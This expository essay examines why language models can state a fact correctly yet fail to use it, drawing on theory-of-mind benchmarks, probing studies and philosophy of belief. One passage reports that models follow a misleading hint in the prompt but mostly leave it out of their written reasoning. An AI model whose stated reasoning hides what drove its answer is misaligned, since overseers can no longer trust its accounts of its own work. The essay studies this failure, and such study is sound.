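# Why an AI model can state a belief correctly and still fail to act on it

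## Knowing a fact, saying it and using it

A large language model is a computer program that continues text by calculating which words are likely to come next. It uses this calculation for everything it does, from answering questions to carrying out tasks on a computer. A model can answer a direct question about a fact correctly and then fail to use that fact when making a choice that depends on it. Researchers call this mismatch the knowing–doing gap, the belief–action gap or the explicit-to-applied gap, among other names. Humans show related mismatches, which philosophers and psychologists were studying well before language models existed.

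*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the gap with a short story. A can of Pringles on a supermarket shelf contains mouldy chips, and Mary carries it to the cashier. When asked whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould, a model correctly answers no, since she can't see through the can. When asked whether she will now pay for the chips or report the mould, the same model answers that she will report it, even though she can't report mould she doesn't know about. The model is also told that Mary paid and asked whether that was reasonable. The typical wrong answer is that it was not, which would be fair only if she had known about the mould.

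Both mistakes would be correct answers if Mary had looked inside. The model bases its prediction on what is in the can and not on what Mary knows about it, even though it has just shown that it can work out what she knows. Some models often make this mistake. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, answered 99.4% of the awareness questions correctly but only 28.9% of the questions about behaviour, where guessing would have got about half right.

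### How a model arrives at an answer

Developers train a language model on large amounts of text instead of writing rules for it to follow. During training, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the model learns its own strategies, which are spread over the billions of computations behind each word. Training produces the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that stay fixed once training ends. The weights contain whatever the model has learned about supermarkets, mould and shoppers. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) treats them as the model's long-term knowledge, which only further training can change.

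Activations are the temporary numbers that a model calculates from a particular text. It calculates them in a stack of layers, each working on the output of the layer below. Qwen 2.5 7B, a fairly small model from Alibaba, has 28 layers, and each produces 3,584 numbers for every word or word fragment in the text. Changing "mouldy" to "salted" in the story changes the activations but not the weights.

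A forward pass is one trip through all the layers, from the text to a probability for every possible next word fragment. The program picks a fragment, adds it to the text and makes another pass. If the question about Mary's behaviour arrives in a fresh prompt (the text that a model receives), the model doesn't have its earlier answer about her awareness unless someone pastes it in. Researchers sometimes do this, and usually call that test condition a reminder. Without a reminder, the two answers are more like those of two identical copies of a person, each answering one question, than like one person contradicting herself. But the model had the same weights and the same story both times, so whatever allowed it to work out that Mary was unaware was also available when it answered the question about her behaviour.

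A chain of thought is reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Each word goes back into the input, so later passes can build on what earlier ones produced, which often helps with problems that take several steps. But the reasoning can still leave out the fact that matters. In another story by Gu and colleagues, Emily has hidden a venomous snake in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox towards the community garden. OpenAI's GPT-4o, told to think step by step, listed the snake, noted that the neighbour would care about safety, and concluded that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. One step assumed that the neighbour knew or suspected what was in the box, but no step considered how the neighbour could have found out.

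The last tool is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a single fact from a model's activations. They run many stories through the model, record the activations, label each story "character aware" or "character unaware", and train the classifier to predict the label from the activations. If it then succeeds on new stories, the activations carry that information. This doesn't show that the model uses the information, and probes have other pitfalls.

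### Whose belief the question is about

A "belief question" can be about what another person believes, such as "Does Mary know about the mould?", or about what the model itself takes to be true, such as "Is there a wall to your left?" Answering the first kind requires what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and other mental states and to reason from them.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied the gap with questions of the wall kind. They had gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, move step by step through a small maze drawn in text, where it had to fetch a key, get through a locked door and reach a goal. They also queried the model separately about the same positions: where the walls were, whether it held the key, what each move would lead to. In three cases that they present as illustrations, the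 model answered correctly that a direction was blocked and chose that direction anyway. Three cases out of 3,194 recorded decisions show that this can happen and tell us nothing about how often. They do show the gap with no second mind in the picture. (Okcu and colleagues use "belief" as a label for what they measured, without implying human-like cognition, and the word carries no more than that here until the evidence is in.)

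Both kinds of question belong to the subject, because "Mary does not know" is also a claim the model makes. But a finding about one kind may not hold for the other. In the Mary story, the model must track both the actual state of the can and what Mary believes about it, and Gu and colleagues consider theory of mind harder than ordinary multi-step reasoning for this reason. A model can go wrong by using the actual state where it should use Mary's belief, in which case its information about the mould causes the error. The maze wall involves only one view of the world, so confusion between perspectives cannot explain an error there, and a remedy that directs a model towards Mary's point of view has no obvious counterpart.

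Research on models' internals gives another reason for caution. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) trained probes on a model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Some probes had to recover what an all-seeing reader would believe about a situation, and others what a character in it believes. Many heads carried enough information to recover the all-seeing reader's belief. For the character's belief, probes on most heads did no better than a baseline, although some heads carried both. So a result about how well a model encodes the state of its own surroundings is little evidence of how well it encodes a character's beliefs about theirs.

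### Three places where knowledge can show

A report is what a person or model says when asked directly about a fact. Use is the fact's effect on a choice or prediction when the question is not about the fact itself. A language model does both in text, so we have to distinguish them by the wording of the question. An explicit question is about what someone knows or believes ("is Mary aware of the mould?"), while an applied question is about a prediction or judgment that depends on that knowledge or belief ("will she pay?"). A model may also have an internal representation of the fact, which is information about it in the model's activations, whether or not that information reaches the output.

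Several papers measure a "gap" between knowing a fact, saying it and using it, but they compare different pairs of the three. Saxena and colleagues subtract a model's accuracy on applied questions from its accuracy on explicit ones, which compares what the model reports with what it uses. Okcu and colleagues' belief–action gap compares the model's chosen move with the best move available, given the position that a probe decodes and an estimate of what the model prefers. It leaves out the model's reports because those come from separate forward passes. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) measured a "knowledge-action gap" in medical cases, which is the difference between what a probe can read and what the model's answers get right. A model could have a large gap on one of these measures and none on another.

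Internal representation needs the most careful definition, because it is far from obvious what it means for a model to "know" an answer it never gives. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) proposes a definition that does not depend on any single answer. For each question, plausible right and wrong answers are collected, and every right answer is paired with every wrong one. The model's knowledge of the fact, as measured by a given scoring method, is the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher. With two right answers and three wrong ones, there are six pairs, and a method that orders five of them correctly gives a result of 5/6. The scores can come from the model's output probabilities or from a probe on its activations. The paper uses the term "hidden knowledge" for cases where the probe does clearly better than every score based on output probabilities.

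| Pattern | Fact shows in | Fact missing from | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report without use | Direct answer | Choice or prediction | A model answers that Mary is unaware of the mould, then predicts that she will report it, an error typical of the tests by Gu and colleagues |
| Use without report | Choice or prediction | What the model or person states | Models follow a hint in the prompt but, as van Duijn and colleagues relate, mostly leave it out of their written reasoning |
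| Internal representation without report | Activations | Direct answer | Gekhman and colleagues found right answers that a probe ranked first and the model never produced |
| Internal representation without use | Activations | Choice or prediction | A probe separates dangerous from harmless medical cases while, in the study by Basu and colleagues, the model's advice misses most of the dangerous ones |

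The most surprising cases are the right answers that a model never produced. Gekhman and colleagues asked three open models about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a given book or who is married to whom, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. Often all 1,000 were wrong, so the researchers added the right answer to the list. For 9% of the questions, the probe scored that added answer above every wrong one.

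In the medical study, doctors had marked 144 of 400 patient cases as hazardous. Qwen 2.5 7B identified 65 of those, or 45%, in the advice it wrote. A probe on the same model's activations had an AUROC of 98.2%, which means it would score a random hazardous case above a random harmless one about 98% of the time. Basu and colleagues subtract the first percentage from the second to get a gap of 53 points. I would not rely on that figure, because it subtracts a detection rate from a measure of ranking quality, but a probe that ranks cases this well could detect far more than 65 of the hazardous ones.

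A system may use information that it is unable to report, or that it simply doesn't report. People with blindsight, a result of brain damage, are an example of the first. They deny seeing anything in part of their visual field, yet Dienes and Perner, in *The metacognitive implications of the implicit-explicit distinction*, note that they can reliably indicate whether a shape shown there was a square or a circle. With models, the usual evidence comes from putting a hint in the prompt. In the standard failure, described in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), the final answer switches to match a misleading hint, while the chain of thought stays almost the same and never mentions it. Nobody asked the model about the hint, so it may have been able to report the influence even though it didn't. The rate of reporting also depends on which part of the output is checked. Young (2026), in *Lie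 to Me*, searched the output of open reasoning models for keywords and found acknowledgements of the hint in roughly 87.5% of cases in the reasoning text and 28.6% in the answer text.

### Two senses of "implicit"

Psychologists call knowledge implicit when people show it in what they do but cannot put it into words. *Unconscious knowledge* (Augusto, 2011) gives the example of native speakers, most of whom cannot state the rules they follow but are very good at spotting mistakes. *Implicit learning of unfamiliar tone sandhi patterns in lexical recognition*, a study of how people pick up unfamiliar sound patterns, describes common tests for implicit knowledge. In one, participants judge test items and then describe any pattern they noticed. If they score above chance but cannot state the rule, their knowledge counts as implicit. Confidence ratings can also point to implicit knowledge, either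 when people score above chance on answers they believe to be guesses or when their confidence is unrelated to their accuracy.

In AI papers, "implicit" often describes how a model applies a fact. The subtitle of *SimpleToM* contrasts "explicit" inference about mental states with "implicit" application. The application is implicit because the question about paying or reporting doesn't indicate that Mary's knowledge matters. By the psychologists' test, the model's knowledge that Mary is unaware is explicit, because the model states it when asked. The two senses are nearly opposite, since a blindsight patient uses information they cannot report, whereas the model in the Mary story fails to use a fact it does report. Applying the psychologists' findings on "implicit knowledge" directly to the model's "implicit" failure therefore gets the comparison backwards.

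"Implicit" has other meanings that could cause confusion. Gu and colleagues also call Mary's unawareness implicit in the story, meaning only that the text avoids words like "see" and "notice". Two surveys, *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Opening the Black Box* (2026), use "implicit reasoning" for inference that runs through several steps inside the activations with no written chain of thought. A model that reasons this way could still give a good report afterwards.

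From here on, this report uses "implicit knowledge" only in the psychologists' sense of knowledge that shows in performance but that its owner cannot report. "Implicit use" means applying a fact without being told that it is relevant, and "unwritten reasoning" means reasoning that leaves no written steps.

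## What makes knowledge explicit or implicit

Psychologists' tests show whether people can state what they know, but they don't explain why someone might state a fact without acting on it, or act on a fact they can't state. Logicians, philosophers and psychologists have proposed several explanations, most of them for humans or for older kinds of AI program. The fact that Mary is unaware of the mould can illustrate how these explanations differ.

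### What follows from a belief

*A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief* (Levesque, 1984) formally distinguishes an agent's explicit beliefs, the fairly small set it actually holds, from its implicit beliefs, which also include everything that follows logically from that set. An agent may never work out some of these consequences, let alone act on them. Because this is yet another sense of "implicit", "underived consequence" is a safer name for a belief the agent hasn't worked out.

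Levesque was correcting a flaw in the standard logic of belief, which goes back to the logician Jaakko Hintikka. In that logic, an agent believes a sentence if the sentence is true in every possible world that fits the agent's beliefs. If p is true in all those worlds and q follows from p, q is also true in all of them, so the agent automatically believes q. By the same reasoning, it believes every theorem of mathematics. No finite reasoner is like this, because the rules of arithmetic determine the answers to infinitely many sums, more than any memory could hold, and working out even one takes time. Levesque therefore defined explicit belief using "situations" in place of complete worlds. A situation can leave a sentence undecided or support both the sentence and its negation. An agent can then explicitly believe "p" and "if p then q" without explicitly believing q.

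Report without use is consistent with this picture, since a model could work out that Mary is unaware and say so without taking the further step of inferring what she will do. But a model that misses this step should perform at chance, and Llama-3.1-8B did much worse than chance on Saxena and colleagues' behaviour questions. Something must have pushed it towards the wrong answer, and underived consequences don't explain what. Levesque's logic makes no prediction about use without report, because it doesn't separate speech from action. It also assumes that an agent has a definite set of explicit beliefs. A language model's weights contain no list of sentences, so the nearest equivalent is the text in the prompt, including anything the model has already written.

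### The cost of getting at a fact

"5" and "the fifth root of 3125" refer to the same number, but most readers have to calculate the second. Kirsh (1990) proposed in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?* that the more computation a system needs to extract a piece of information, the less explicit that information is for that system. The same expression can therefore be more explicit for one reader than for another, since someone who has memorised the powers of five gets the answer almost at once. Steiner (2005), in *Mental Explicitness*, quotes Kirsh's summary that explicitness "really concerns how quickly information can be accessed", retrieved or otherwise put to use.

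The amount of computation needed also depends on the task. The explicit question about Mary requires one inference, and the applied question requires a second, from what she knows to what she will do. A model has a fixed number of layers to make these inferences before it produces the next word. Kirsh's measure therefore predicts that a model will report a fact but fail to use it when the applied question takes more computation than those layers allow. It also predicts that a fact can be used but not reported, when the process that guides action needs little computation to use it and the process that forms sentences needs a lot. For example, a cook can know by the feel of the spatula when to flip an egg and be unable to describe that feeling. In a language model, a sentence in the prompt saying that Mary is unaware would make that fact about as explicit as it can get, so a reminder should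 help a great deal.

The philosopher Andy Clark, whom Steiner also quotes, added a second dimension, the variety of ways a system can use the information. *Explicitness* (tsvibt, 2023) describes someone who can define every term in a mathematical expression but doesn't "really know" what the expression means and draws no conclusions from it. The post treats this as partly inexplicit knowledge. By that standard, a model that can use a fact only to answer the awareness question has only partly explicit knowledge of it, although it passes the psychologists' test.

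Steiner objects that Kirsh and Clark describe how information is accessed rather than how a system represents it. Their view makes a fact stored but unused in memory as explicit as one that a person is thinking about now, if both are easy to access. It also implies that much of what the visual system computes is not explicit, because most other processes cannot access it, even though it affects behaviour. Steiner proposes instead that a system represents a fact explicitly when a distinct physical structure occurs in it whose function is to carry that fact. Two such structures may share some parts but not all.

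This disagreement matters for interpreting probes. Steiner's definition excludes facts stored in a model's weights when the same weights carry many facts at once. It could include a pattern of activations that carries "Mary is unaware", even if the rest of the model didn't use the pattern. But a successful probe would not establish that the pattern's function is to carry this fact. On Kirsh's measure, the pattern is explicit only if the model itself can read it with little computation. His measure is closer to the gap between stating a belief and acting on it, but it risks circularity. Saying that the model didn't use a fact because the fact wasn't explicit enough explains nothing unless someone measures, separately from the failure, how much computation it takes to extract the fact.

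### The parts of a fact

Dienes and Perner (1998), in *A theory of implicit and explicit knowledge*, ask which parts of a known fact a mind represents and which it leaves to the circumstances. They borrow a game from the philosopher P. F. Strawson, in which a player sees an animal and calls out "cat" or "dog". The call tells listeners that this particular animal is a cat, but the only part that gets a word is the property of being a cat. Applied to Mary, their analysis gives five steps:

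1. The property: being unaware of the mould.
2. The particular case: it is Mary who is unaware.
3. Truth and time: Mary really is unaware now, as opposed to in a supposition or at some earlier point.
4. The attitude: this is something known, as opposed to guessed or wished for.
5. The knower: I am the one who knows it.

Within a single representation, each step requires the ones before it. For instance, a mind can't mark something as true unless it already represents what is true of whom. The fourth step, the most demanding, requires the mind to represent that it has the information, that the information is accurate, that it takes the information to be accurate, and that the information came from a reliable source such as eyesight.

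People can act on the first step alone. In an experiment by the psychologist Anthony Marcel, a word such as "doctor" appeared too briefly for people to notice it. They were then quicker to recognise "nurse" as a word than if the hidden word had been "table". The property was enough to produce this effect, without a record that any word had appeared. People do need such a record to answer a question about what was just on the screen from knowledge rather than a hunch. Dienes and Perner call this question a direct test, because it refers to the fact being tested, and the "nurse" task an indirect test. Their theory mainly predicts that people can use knowledge they cannot report.

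The model in the Mary story shows the reverse pattern: it passes the direct test, the awareness question, but fails the indirect one, the question about paying. Its correct direct answer may reflect less knowledge than it seems to. Dienes and Perner warn that people often get direct questions right by guessing from the first thing that comes to mind. Similarly, a story with a sealed can and a hidden defect might prompt the answer "unaware" much as a cat prompts the word "cat". The model would then have no fact about Mary herself to base a prediction on. Adding a second shopper who has looked inside the can would help to test this, because the model would have to keep track of who knows what.

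The theory also allows for someone to state a rule correctly without using it. Three-year-olds who have learned to sort cards by colour can state a new rule, to sort by shape, and still go on sorting by colour. According to Dienes and Perner, the old response is stronger, so the child gives it by default. To override it, the child has to pick out the new response by its content and represent it as something intended, which takes more than reciting the rule. A model might have a comparable habit of linking mouldy food with complaints. That would explain scores below chance, because a strong habit keeps producing the same wrong answer.

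Dienes and Perner say that a system represents a fact explicitly if it has an internal state whose function is to indicate that fact, and if it could have been in a different state had the fact been different. A successful probe doesn't show that the model treats Mary's unawareness as true. The sentence "I know that Mary is unaware" wouldn't establish the last two steps either, since a model can learn to write "I know" from human writing.

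### Rules that people state and rules that run

The programmers of early AI systems had to decide how to store general knowledge. In Dienes and Perner's example, a program can store the sentence "every human is mortal" and look it up when needed, or it can contain a procedure that adds "is mortal" to the record of each human it processes. The sentence is declarative knowledge and the procedure is procedural knowledge, a distinction that John Anderson brought into psychological modelling in the 1970s. The procedure is faster because the program has nothing to look up, but a program that has only the procedure can't check whether the rule is true or suppose that it is false.

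Both mismatches follow from this distinction. A model could have the declarative knowledge that Mary is unaware and that people act on what they know, but no procedure that applies it when predicting behaviour. It could then say that Mary is unaware without using that fact in its prediction. Or it could have a procedure that predicts payment unless the story shows a shopper noticing something wrong. Its predictions would reflect Mary's ignorance, but it might be unable to say that she is ignorant. In a language model, text in the prompt is the clearest case of declarative knowledge. The weights are harder to classify because, like a procedure, they have an effect only when the model runs, but they also produce its answers to direct questions.

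In Anderson's account of skill, practice turns declarative knowledge into procedures. Researchers on second-language learning have long argued over whether this happens with grammar. A student may be able to explain that English verbs take an "-s" after "she" and still say "she go". *Explicit and implicit knowledge and learning of an additional language* reports a consensus that proficiency draws on both explicit and implicit knowledge, but no agreement on whether explicit knowledge helps to build implicit knowledge. Some researchers hold that enough practice turns a stated rule into fluent use, while others hold that fluency comes only from exposure to the language. A middle position is that rules help indirectly, by making learners notice forms they would otherwise miss.

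The dispute is hard to settle because no test isolates one kind of knowledge. Kim and Godfroid (2023), in *The interface of explicit and implicit second-language knowledge*, tested learners of English at the beginning and end of a university semester. They measured explicit knowledge with untimed judgments of written sentences and a test of knowledge about grammar, and implicit knowledge with timed judgments, a speaking task, and a task in which learners repeated sentences they heard. Time pressure is meant to stop people from consulting a rule, but someone who has practised a rule for years may be able to consult it very quickly. Suzuki (2015), in *Using New Measures of Implicit L2 Knowledge to Study the Interface*, therefore tried to develop measures that separate implicit knowledge from explicit knowledge that has become automatic. *Beyond a unidimensional view* (2026) discusses the reverse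 proposal, that repeated experience gradually makes unconscious knowledge conscious.

The same question arises when developers train a model on sentences that state a fact. If people never learn to use stated rules fluently, and models are like people in this respect, the model will learn to repeat the fact without changing its choices. If the model does choose correctly, Suzuki's problem arises, because the model may have consulted the fact or may have learned a habit that happens to agree with it.

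### From procedure to statement

Anderson's learner starts with a statement and ends up with a skill. The developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith described the opposite route. In Karmiloff-Smith (1986), *From meta-processes to conscious access*, children first master a procedure that can only run as a whole. Their minds then copy the procedure's contents into forms that other processes can use. She called this copying representational redescription. After the first copying, unconscious processes can compare and link the parts of the procedure. After the second, the child has conscious access to the parts, though not necessarily in words. The third translates them into a common code that is close to language, so the child can often state them. Each copy loses some detail, but the original procedure remains available.

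French uses "un mouchoir" for both "a handkerchief" and "one handkerchief". *Representational Redescription* (McClelland, 2021) recounts Karmiloff-Smith's example of a child who first uses the phrase correctly for both meanings, later says "un de mouchoir" for "one handkerchief", and eventually returns to the correct form. The middle form is wrong but marks the distinction. The first and last stages sound the same but rest on different representations. Karmiloff-Smith argued that success sets off these changes, since a child who corrected only failures would have no reason to change a phrase that already worked.

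If a model developed in this way, it would first predict that shoppers like Mary pay, and only later be able to answer questions about what they know. The theory makes it much harder to explain a model that can state knowledge but not use it, because the statement is supposed to grow out of a procedure that already works. *Cognizers' Innards and Connectionist Nets*, a commentary on this work, describes the result as an array of representations at several levels, from which the system can draw the one appropriate to a task. A model that drew on the wrong level might fail to use a fact it can state. But a language model has a simpler way to learn statements without the matching skill, because its training text is full of sentences about who knows what.

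Karmiloff-Smith was sceptical that neural networks redescribe anything. In 1987 she heard McClelland present a small network that learned to judge which side of a balance would go down, and told him that it captured the implicit part of the problem but missed the more important part. McClelland came to agree that standard networks don't represent or manipulate their own knowledge. He suggests that what a network has learned is implicit in its connection weights, and that a pattern of activation describing those weights would be more explicit. His colleague Andrew Lampinen built a system that uses such a pattern to set the weights of a second network, which plays a game. The system learned to turn patterns for winning into patterns for losing, and could then do the same for games where it hadn't practised the change. However, Lampinen designed the redescription, whereas children redescribe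 their knowledge unprompted.

Redescription is a stricter standard than a probe can meet. Activations that carry "Mary is unaware" describe Mary, while redescription would require activations that describe how the model predicts what shoppers do. *Précis of Beyond modularity* (Karmiloff-Smith, 1994) distinguishes information that is in a system from knowledge that is available to it. A chain of thought comes closer to the standard, because a model can write down a rule and read it in later passes, but the written rule may not be the one that produces its answers.

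### Availability for reasoning, speech and action

The philosopher Ned Block used the term "access consciousness" for information that is available at once for reasoning, speech and the control of action. Information can fall short of this by reaching speech without guiding action or, as in blindsight, by guiding action without reaching speech. Block's concept allows for both mismatches but doesn't predict when either will occur, because it defines full availability without explaining how a system achieves it.

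The concept is hard to apply when the two questions about Mary come in separate prompts, because full availability requires one state that can serve all three purposes. Asking both questions in one conversation is a better test. If a model writes that Mary is unaware of the mould and then predicts that she will report it, it made the error even though it could read the fact in its own earlier answer. One such error still proves little, since people also overlook facts that are fully available. The same error across many similar stories is better evidence that the information doesn't reach the process that makes the prediction.

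A model's failure to use a fact about Mary in this test is not evidence for or against its having experiences. Block distinguished access consciousness from phenomenal consciousness, which is what an experience feels like to whoever has it. A model could use every fact it states and still experience nothing. Dienes and Perner treat their theory as one of access consciousness, but they note that some philosophers, such as Peter Carruthers, think the right kind of thoughts about one's own mental states would be enough for experience too.

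## Why a believer may fail to act on a belief

The philosopher Frank Ramsey (1931), in *Foundations of Mathematics and Other Logical Essays*, described a simple belief as "a map of neighbouring space by which we steer". If guiding action is part of what makes something a belief, a belief that guides nothing seems contradictory. Philosophers have dealt with this puzzle in several ways, which we can compare using an everyday example. A commuter reads on Sunday that the bridge on her way to work is closed, and she would say so if asked. On Monday morning she drives to the bridge as usual. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has discussed a similar driver. The maze agent that Okcu and colleagues studied did something similar when it correctly answered that a direction was blocked and then chose that direction.

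### Whether an unused belief is still a belief

On one view, a commuter who says a bridge is closed but drives toward it anyway doesn't believe at that moment that it is closed. Ramsey wrote that it is essential to any belief that we draw conclusions from it and act on it in a certain way. We attribute beliefs to people largely to explain and predict what they do. If the commuter believed the bridge was closed, we would expect her to take a detour, so her route suggests she thinks it is open. Without some such requirement, producing the right sentence would be enough for belief, and a recorded announcement of the closure would count as believing it. The argument is stronger for language models than for people, because a model's training consists largely of learning to produce sentences, and it may produce a true one without this affecting anything else it does.

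The opposite answer is based on the fact that people hold most of their beliefs without using them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Kai, who learns about the potential demotion of Pluto, doesn't think about it for several days, and then reads in his son's science textbook that there are nine planets. He remembers what he learned and doubts the textbook. It would be odd to say that he had stopped believing it in between. The commuter remembers just as easily. If a passenger says "What about the bridge?", she groans and turns round, although the passenger has given her no evidence that it is closed. A belief also doesn't determine an action by itself. A commuter who wanted to photograph the repairs would drive to a bridge that she knew was closed.

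Researchers can give a model a cue like the passenger's question, such as telling it to consider which directions are open before it moves. If the cue contains the answer, any improvement is weaker evidence that the model already had the belief, because "there is a wall to your left" would also help a model that had no belief about where the walls were.

Ramsey's account of general beliefs allows for a belief that is only partly held. He wrote that believing all men are mortal is partly saying so and partly a habit of believing, of each man one encounters, that he is mortal. He thought the habit results from the statement by a psychological law. A model that writes "people can't act on facts they don't know" and then predicts that Mary will report mould she doesn't know about makes the statement but lacks the habit. Ramsey's law is about human minds and may not hold for a language model.

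### Knowing that and knowing how

In the 1940s the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued that knowing how to do something is different from knowing that something is the case. A boy who can recite the rules of chess doesn't know how to play unless he can also make the moves. Ryle rejected the idea that acting intelligently means first consulting a truth and then applying it. People can consult truths badly, for instance by picking an irrelevant one. If consulting a truth well required consulting another truth first, and so on, nobody could ever act.

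Ryle also adapted a puzzle from Lewis Carroll. A pupil accepts the premises of an argument but doesn't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this too, but still doesn't draw the conclusion. More premises won't help, because he lacks the ability to use them.

Unlike this pupil, the commuter knows how to plan a route around a closed bridge, but on Monday she doesn't do it. Ryle's distinction fits a general inability better than a lapse like hers. The three maze errors could be lapses, but Llama-3.1-8B's failure on most of Saxena and colleagues' behaviour questions looks more like a missing skill. If the skill is missing, pasting the model's earlier answer into the prompt is like giving the pupil another premise, and the errors should continue. If they stop, the model could already apply the fact and only needed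 it in the prompt.

### Beliefs that combine with other beliefs

Some information in the mind affects what people think without being something they believe. Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, calls the states that carry such information subdoxastic, meaning roughly "below belief". In one of his examples, E. H. Hess showed men two almost identical photographs of a girl, one retouched to enlarge her pupils. The men found her more attractive in the retouched photograph and could not say why. Their minds had registered the pupils' size, but Stich denies that the men believed the pupils were larger.

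He gives two reasons for drawing the line there. People normally have access to their beliefs, so a cooperative adult who believes something will say so when asked. Beliefs also combine freely to produce new beliefs, which Stich calls inferential integration. Suppose a speaker's mind stores a certain rule of grammar, and she comes to believe that if this rule exists, the linguist Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. A linguist who believes in the same rule will probably conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, but the speaker won't, because her stored rule affects her judgments about sentences and little else.

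The commuter meets both standards for believing that the bridge is closed. She could have inferred over dinner on Sunday that the ferry would be crowded, or that a colleague who lives nearby would be late. Stich explicitly allows that people fail to draw many of the inferences open to them, so one missed inference on Monday is little evidence against her having the belief.

A model that says that Mary is unaware passes the verbal part of the access test. Whether the fact is integrated depends on what else the model can do with it. Researchers could ask whether Mary will be surprised when she opens the can, whether she would recommend the brand to a friend at the checkout, and whether she is lying when she tells the cashier that everything is fine. A model that gets most of these wrong can state the fact but not use it in its other inferences. A model that fails only on the question about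 paying is closer to the commuter.

Stich's theory has no ready category for a fact that a model can report (access) but not combine with others (integration). His clearest examples of subdoxastic states lack both, and he suspects that some common mechanism explains why the two go together in people. A model that had one without the other would show that they need not go together in every system that produces answers.

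Stich also argued against the philosopher Gilbert Harman, who held that whatever serves as data for an inference has some claim to be a belief, even the stimulation of the retina. Stich replied that inference can involve states that aren't beliefs. So on his view, an activation pattern wouldn't count as a belief just because it influences a model's output.

### Information available for one task and not another

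The philosopher David Lewis once thought that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs can't all be true. In 1982 he explained how he had held them all by saying that his beliefs were divided into fragments. Different fragments guided him on different occasions, and no fragment contained all three beliefs.

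Robert Stalnaker also used fragmentation to explain why people don't believe everything that follows from their beliefs. If "p" is in one fragment and "if p then q" is in another, neither fragment contains "q". Levesque dealt with this problem by changing the logic of belief, whereas fragmentation keeps the standard logic within each fragment and explains the missing beliefs by the divisions between fragments.

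In *Seeing and believing*, the philosopher Andy Egan describes people as having several separate systems of belief, or fragments, which drive different aspects of their behaviour in different contexts. Egan argues that this separation can be useful because, if perception sometimes produces false beliefs automatically, keeping them in one fragment limits the damage.

Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, argue that a description of what people know can't explain their behaviour unless it also specifies when they can get at it. Most English speakers know the word "dreamt", yet many draw a blank when asked for a word ending in "mt". A bank manager may dial the combination of a safe without hesitation and be unable to recite it over the phone. In the published version, *Fragmentation and Information Access*, the proposal is to represent a mental state as an "access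 table", a function that assigns to each purpose the information available for that purpose. The commuter and the model would have entries like these:

| Purpose | Information available |
|---|---|
| The commuter answers a question about the bridge | The bridge is closed |
| The commuter drives to work | Her usual route crosses the bridge |
| The model answers whether Mary is aware of the mould | The can contains mould; Mary can't see it |
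| The model predicts what Mary will do | The can contains mould |

The table exactly describes a model that reports a belief without using it, but anyone could fill in a table like this to fit any behaviour after seeing it. The table explains the behaviour only if its entries carry over to new cases. They would carry over, for example, if the model lost track of Mary's unawareness whenever a question was about action, whether the story involved mould, snakes or anything else.

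The account suits the study of models because it doesn't depend on the word "belief". *The Fragmentation of Belief* (Bendaña and Mandelbaum, 2021) invites readers who want to reserve that word for more respectable states to say "information" instead, and the question of how a mind organises what it stores remains the same.

Information can be out of reach even when it isn't stored separately. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes fragmentation from an account in which a thinker has the representation but must process it to get the information out. This is close to Kirsh's idea that explicitness depends on computation. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives the example of a player who makes a chess move without realising that it leads to an easy checkmate. Schwarz writes that the player's problem is one of access rather than ignorance. He finds fragmentation more promising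 than some rival models of such failures, but still a crude simplification, which is understandable because the player can see the whole position on the board.

The Mary story is more like the chess position than like Lewis's map of Princeton. The prompt includes the full story for both questions, so the model has all the information about the can each time. It still has to infer that Mary is unaware, and it may do so when asked about her awareness but not when asked about paying. Separate storage is a more natural explanation when a model fails to use a fact that it learned during training and has to retrieve from its weights.

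### Habits and partial beliefs

Many visitors to a glass walkway above the Grand Canyon tremble even though they believe it will hold them. The philosopher Tamar Gendler uses this case to introduce alief, an automatic state that links a representation of the situation with a feeling and a readiness to act. Looking down activates the idea of a long drop, along with fear and an urge to step back. Gendler argues that beliefs change with evidence while aliefs change mainly through habit and exposure, so a visitor can be certain that the glass is strong and still tremble just as much.

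The commuter's case involves less feeling but has the same structure, since the familiar junction triggers the familiar turn. If a model habitually links mouldy food with complaints, that habit would work the same way. It could also explain errors that all go in one direction, which access tables can't explain as well. The idea can be tested with a harmless secret, such as a can containing one crisp fewer than usual. The model should make fewer errors because it would have no habitual response to override. "Competing response" is a safer term than "alief" for what happens in a model, since it implies nothing about feelings.

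Gendler and Stich both side with what the person says. In their view, the visitor believes the walkway is safe because that attitude responds to evidence (Gendler) or connects with other beliefs (Stich), and the trembling comes from a more primitive state. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* disputes this, arguing that the states behind what people say are less sophisticated than philosophers suppose and the states behind non-verbal behaviour are more sophisticated. According to the paper, both kinds of state meet Gendler's and Stich's standards imperfectly, so they are equally good candidates for belief.

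This objection is worth taking seriously for models. The correct answer could be the kind of guess that Dienes and Perner warn about, while the wrong prediction draws on a great deal of information about shoppers and spoiled food. If so, it may be a mistake to treat the correct answer as what the model "really" believes and the wrong choice as a slip, natural as that reading is.

In Schwitzgebel's view, to believe something is to have a broad set of dispositions, such as to say it, act on it, draw conclusions from it, and be surprised if it turns out false. He holds that someone who has only some of them is in between believing and not believing, and is most accurately described by saying which ones she has. His best-known example is Juliet, a professor who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent but reacts to her own students with a consistent racial bias.

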